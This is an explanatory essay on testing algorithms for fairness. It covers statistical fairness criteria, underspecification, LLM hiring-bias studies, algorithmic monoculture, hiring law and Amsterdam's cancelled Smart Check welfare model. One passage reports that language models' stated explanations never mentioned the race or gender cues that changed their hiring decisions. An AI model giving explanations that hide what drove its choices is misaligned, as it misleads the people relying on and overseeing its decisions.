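Some philosophers reject most of the proposed statistical criteria for fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden imagines that each person holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and that a predictor reads the label. This seems perfectly fair. In one room, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while in another room the chances are 60% and 40%. If the predictor says "heads" for every chance above 50%, its false positive rate is 10%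 in the first room and 40% in the second, although half the coins in each room land heads on average. Hedden concludes that of the 11 criteria he examined, only calibration could be necessary for fairness.

*People are not coins* (2022) objects that different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. This matters because a coin's label gives its true chance of landing heads, whereas a risk score estimates a person's risk from other people's records. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) also warns that intuitions about very simple examples can mislead when applied to real algorithms.

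Sharad Goel, who worked on the admissions experiments described earlier, argues in an abstract published in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it should protect, and that calibration does little to guarantee fair decisions. He prefers treating people with similar risks similarly, but that depends on measuring risk well, which biased labels prevent.

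*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist can certify a model as fair, however many criteria it includes, because groups can always differ in some way that the checklist does not measure. A test can still rule out particular harms. For example, if the main danger is jailing people who would not reoffend, a tool's false positive rate deserves more weight than its average accuracy.

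### Models that tie on the test but differ in use

Models that do equally well on the usual test can behave differently elsewhere, although developers often assume they are interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that differ in this way. They tested for this by training models repeatedly with the same data and method, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the model's starting point.

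Researchers made 100 versions of the language model BERT for each of two tasks. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All the versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In the other task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate versions were not clearly more stereotyped, so developers could have chosen a less stereotyped one with little loss of accuracy, but only if they had tested for stereotypes.

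Medical software showed the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between the versions on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions were similarly calibrated on the four familiar camera types but very differently calibrated on the new one.

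The accuracy of ten versions of a model for diagnosing skin conditions also varied more within some skin types than it did overall. Chance was unlikely to explain the greater variation for one type, which had 798 test images, but another type had only 109, too few for a reliable conclusion.

These models are small and old by current standards, but the experiment implies that a test result for any model describes only the version tested. After developers retrain the model, the new version may behave differently even if its average score is the same.

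### Making test prompts more realistic

The wording of a test can matter as much as a language model's training. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts, these instructions worked, and the models showed almost no bias.

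The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B, an openly available model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. With the description from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing the parts about diversity made little difference.

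Small changes to the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, the researchers used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either attribute. Removing names would not have solved the problem, because some models also favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni network of a historically Black college.

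Editing the models' internal calculations worked more reliably. The researchers located the pattern of internal activity that differed between, for example, Black and white applicants, and set it to the midpoint for everyone. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, which employers that rent a commercial model rarely have.

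The more realistic prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study covered only Black and white men and women. Newer models may also respond differently. Gao and colleagues found much smaller gaps in several 2026 models, but they gave every model the same prompt, so they did not test whether the gaps change with context. Implicit associations that remain after preference tuning are another reason to test with more than one kind of prompt.

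### What a fixed test set leaves out

A fixed test set contains cases collected before the test, and the model's answers do not change them. A test can therefore show that a patrol forecast predicts last year's crime records well, but not where officers would go next year or which crimes they would then record. Similarly, a lender's test set contains no repayment records for people the lender turned down.

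Developers can simulate these effects, as Ensign and colleagues did for police patrols, but the results depend on their assumptions about how people will respond. In the experiment with happy and sad faces, a test of the network alone would have found its bias but not the growing bias of the people who worked with it.

### One model used by many employers

A test at one company also cannot show what happens when many companies use the same system. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of the same applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, about one applicant in 9,500 is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model and cut-off, 40% are rejected by all ten. Each employer's rejection rate is 40% in both cases.

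Researchers call this dependence on the same or similar systems an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes how Kyle Behm was repeatedly rejected for jobs and later learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

The pymetrics data show a weaker form of this problem on a large scale. Only 42 of the company's 555 models screened applicants for more than one employer, but the models drew on many of the same games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been unrelated and every position had rejected the average 42% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with an expected 0.02%.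 These expected figures are rough because some positions reject more people than others, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and still found more repeated rejections than chance would produce.

The researchers also analysed the field experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large US employers, and found no excess of repeated rejections. They suggest the pattern may be distinctive to centralised screening. But the experiment's fictitious applicants were designed to be equally attractive to employers, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Some people may have failed repeatedly at pymetrics because they suited none of the jobs. The researchers could not check this because they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

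A simulation suggests that few people were unsuitable for everything. When pymetrics scored 939 applicants with 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. But people don't apply everywhere. If they applied only to positions related to their earlier choices, they would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent of each other.

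Companies that use different models can still share a bias. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) reports that training on the same data reliably made systems more likely to reject the same people. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended largely on how developers adapted it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that a shared algorithm can also hurt employers by making hiring decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives.

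### What can find more of these biases

A staged pilot, such as the one Amsterdam ran for Smart Check, lets a small number of people use a system on real cases before a wider release. This can expose problems that depend on real prompts, cameras or working habits. But a pilot with 1,000 people includes only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. It may also end before a feedback loop becomes visible. A pilot at one employer cannot show whether the same person is rejected by many employers.

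Pilots are more informative when they include a human baseline, meaning the results of people doing the same task without the system. A system's disparity may be smaller than the one it replaces, and no system can meet every fairness criterion. The two sets of results must also be comparable. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that distinctively Black names faced discrimination at 7% of positions in the field experiment. This is lower than the 10.6% at pymetrics, but the two figures cannot show whether people or algorithms discriminate more, because the first comes from comparing equivalent CVs and the second from comparing real applicants.

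Monitoring after release can eventually provide enough data on small groups. If a system assesses 20,000 people without the predicted trait each month, 200 of them will belong to a group that makes up 1% of the total. It would take ten or eleven months to collect enough cases to distinguish a false positive rate of 12% in that group from a rate of 10% for everyone else. The system could harm people throughout that time, so monitoring works best for decisions that an organisation can reverse. Monitoring also requires data on who belongs to each group and what happened to people afterwards, which employers lack for most of the applicants they reject.

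Outside audits reduce the risk that a company tests only what it expects to pass, but their value depends on what the auditor can see. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before use, and researchers in a study it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected had been built to avoid adverse impact. The disparities at individual positions emerged only when Bommasani and colleagues obtained four years of real recommendations, under an agreement that gave pymetrics no veto over their findings. They worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily, and suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

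Of these measures, monitoring across employers addresses the largest gap in tests before release, because it can detect both small disparities and repeated rejections. It cannot replace those tests, which can catch large errors before they hurt anyone.

### What the law requires before release

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The law was the first of its kind in the US, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not set a maximum disparity, and auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

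The city's guidance also allows an audit to use data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the guidance's worked example seems to merge all the data, which could hide the kind of disparity they found. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

The law remained in force in late 2026, and enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive action from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces this law among many others.

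The European Union's AI Act goes further. It classes systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk, and requires providers to manage risks, examine their data for possible biases and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. But according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and similar uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This was partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

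Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties did not change. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly delayed the deadlines and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. For now, a company can release a hiring system in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although existing discrimination law still applies.

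## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam used bias tests, a human baseline, a pilot and outside scrutiny when it built Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. The city began designing it in 2019 and cancelled it in late 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from start to finish.

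Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can delay payments that people need. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of applications with real errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), people who receive too much have to pay it back, and the city cared more about preventing this debt than about catching as many fraudsters as possible.

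### The design

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns how each characteristic affects the prediction and adds up the effects. Staff could therefore see how much each characteristic contributed to a person's score. The model used 15 characteristics, including applicants' assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies for them such as postcodes.

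Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged and went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

Amsterdam trained its model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

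### An equal burden of wrongful investigation

The city had to choose among several conflicting definitions of fairness. It decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups, and measured this with the false positive share:

false positive share = (people in the group whom the model wrongly flags) / (everyone in the group)

This differs from the false positive rate, which counts only people who do not warrant investigation. The first version of the model produced these results:

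| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures, but a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. The city rejected the share of wrong flags as a fairness measure because it thought this measure focused too much on efficiency and too little on the harm to vulnerable groups.

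The city's measure can also miss a disparity between groups. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the two groups would have carried an equal burden by this measure. But a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

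### The first test

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

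The city found the opposite pattern in its caseworkers' decisions. Caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men, so the model had not simply copied their choices about whom to investigate. One possible reason is that it learned from the results of investigations, which may contain different biases. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warned of this kind of label bias.

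### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. A common version of the method gives each case this weight:

weight = (number of such cases if the label were equally common in every group) / (actual number of such cases)

Suppose the data contain 600 Western and 400 non-Western applicants, and half of all 1,000 cases have the label "investigation-worthy".

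| Type of case | Actual number | Number if the label were equally common | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

Training multiplies the penalty for each error by the weight of the case. After weighting, the label is equally common in both groups, so a feature no longer improves predictions merely because it reveals nationality. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions as those in the example.

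Reweighting can also affect people outside the groups it targets. Smart Check had no data on applicants' nationality, so reweighting could favour non-Western applicants only by lowering the scores for characteristics more common among them. This would also benefit anyone else with those characteristics and make people without them relatively more likely to be flagged.

When the city tested the reweighted model, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct any other bias, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people,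 and the reweighted model put them at an even greater disadvantage. The city later said that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* quotes a researcher who worked on fair algorithms in consultation with the city. She concluded that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises", and found that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

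### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on real applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications.

| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers before the pilot | More wrong flags for Dutch applicants | More wrong flags for women |
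| First model, test | About 30% more for non-Dutch applicants | 14% more for men |
| Reweighted model, test | Almost equal | Still more for men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | More for Dutch applicants | 22% more for women |

The model had also failed at its main practical task. It sent more people to investigators than the old process had and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

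The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the increase in investigations. Pulitzer Center describes a plan for a human to review each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, nobody could compare the model's decisions with the caseworkers' on the same applications, and the comparison has to rely on caseworkers' earlier results with different applicants. Those results are enough to show that Smart Check had no obvious advantage, but not whether it was better or worse than the caseworkers.

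Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low because "investigation-worthy" cases were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. If half the training cases were investigation-worthy but only 7% of real applicants were, and the groups were otherwise alike, a real applicant with a score of 0.56, calibrated on the training data, would have roughly a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off does not by itself explain why the bias changed direction.

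### Why the bias changed direction

Chance could account for some of the change. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, or women 22% more often. The plausible range would run from 8% fewer wrong flags for women to 61% more. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the range would be 1% to 47% more. A gap of this size could be hard to distinguish from chance unless the model wrongly flagged a large share of applicants.

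Reweighting alone does not explain the reversals, because in the earlier test the reweighted model wrongly flagged men more often and treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally. The gender pattern reversed only when the city used the model on new applications. But reweighting may have made the reversal by nationality more likely. In the first model's results, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. At those error rates, flagging 40% of each group would have meant wrongly flagging 15.8% of Dutch applicants and 13.3% of non-Dutch ones. To wrongly flag equal shares of both groups, the model had to keep flagging non-Dutch applicants more often, so even a modest move toward equal flagging could leave Dutch applicants worse off on the city's measure.

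A change in the applicants could explain both reversals. The test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and people who applied in 2023 may have differed in their assets, housing or benefit histories. Staff may also have judged cases differently in the pilot because, unlike the test, it had consequences for applicants. Both explanations fit the decline in the model's performance, but there is no direct evidence for either.

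Running the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications would help separate the effects of reweighting from those of new applicants. But the pilot mainly investigated people whom the reweighted model had flagged, so it would be hard to tell how often the original model was wrong about people whom only it flagged. Investigating randomly chosen applicants as well would provide that information.

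### Stopping the project

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not rule out that the algorithm was discriminating. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

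The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, which had approved it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final decision to shelve the project to autumn 2024, but the other accounts date the end of the pilot to 2023.

The Pulitzer Center suggests that the process could be seen as a success, because the city tested an idea, found that it did not work and stopped before it could harm many more people. De Koning had approached the project as an experiment that might fail, although he did not think the results were a reason to abandon it. Calling the process a success has some merit. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk-scoring model for bias, whereas Amsterdam measured bias in both its algorithm and its caseworkers and let outsiders check the results.

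But the tests before the pilot had made the city too confident. In the Algorithm Register, it told the public that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The pilot contradicted both claims, and by then some applicants had faced unnecessary investigations.

### The objection to scoring everyone

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates that advises the city, had opposed the project since 2021. Its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but the Council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022, before the first bias test, it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that using an algorithm on all applications was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

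At that rate, about 48 of the pilot's 1,600 applications would have been fraudulent. The number of cases Smart Check was meant to find was higher, because the city also wanted to catch honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. But better test results would not have answered the Council's objection, which did not depend on the model being biased or inaccurate.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues more broadly against risk profiling. It argues that profiling extends systems historically used to maintain social and racial hierarchies, and that false accusations cause serious distress and stigma. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected to using past data to judge people's future behaviour. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

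Cancelling Smart Check left the caseworkers' biased process in place, which is the main difficulty for critics. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision" for this reason. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that the Council had always said so. The Council's argument about proportionality is therefore better understood as a call to treat applicants with less suspicion in general than as a defence of caseworkers.

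Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city executive's reply to the city's audit office, had argued that well-designed algorithms can be more objective than staff, whose biases may be harder to detect. Smart Check did not show this, but the city could compare the algorithm with its staff only because it had measured both.

In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) argue that general principles of Dutch administrative law are too abstract to settle questions such as which variables and fairness measures a city should use. They propose that independent groups publish reasoned judgements on individual cases for other organisations to consult. These judgements would not be binding, but they would make choices like Amsterdam's easier to debate.

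The city has not returned to AI for evaluating welfare applications. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city acknowledged that it could not entirely prevent human bias. It planned a new pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by specific suspicions, to find out how much bias affects whom its staff investigate.
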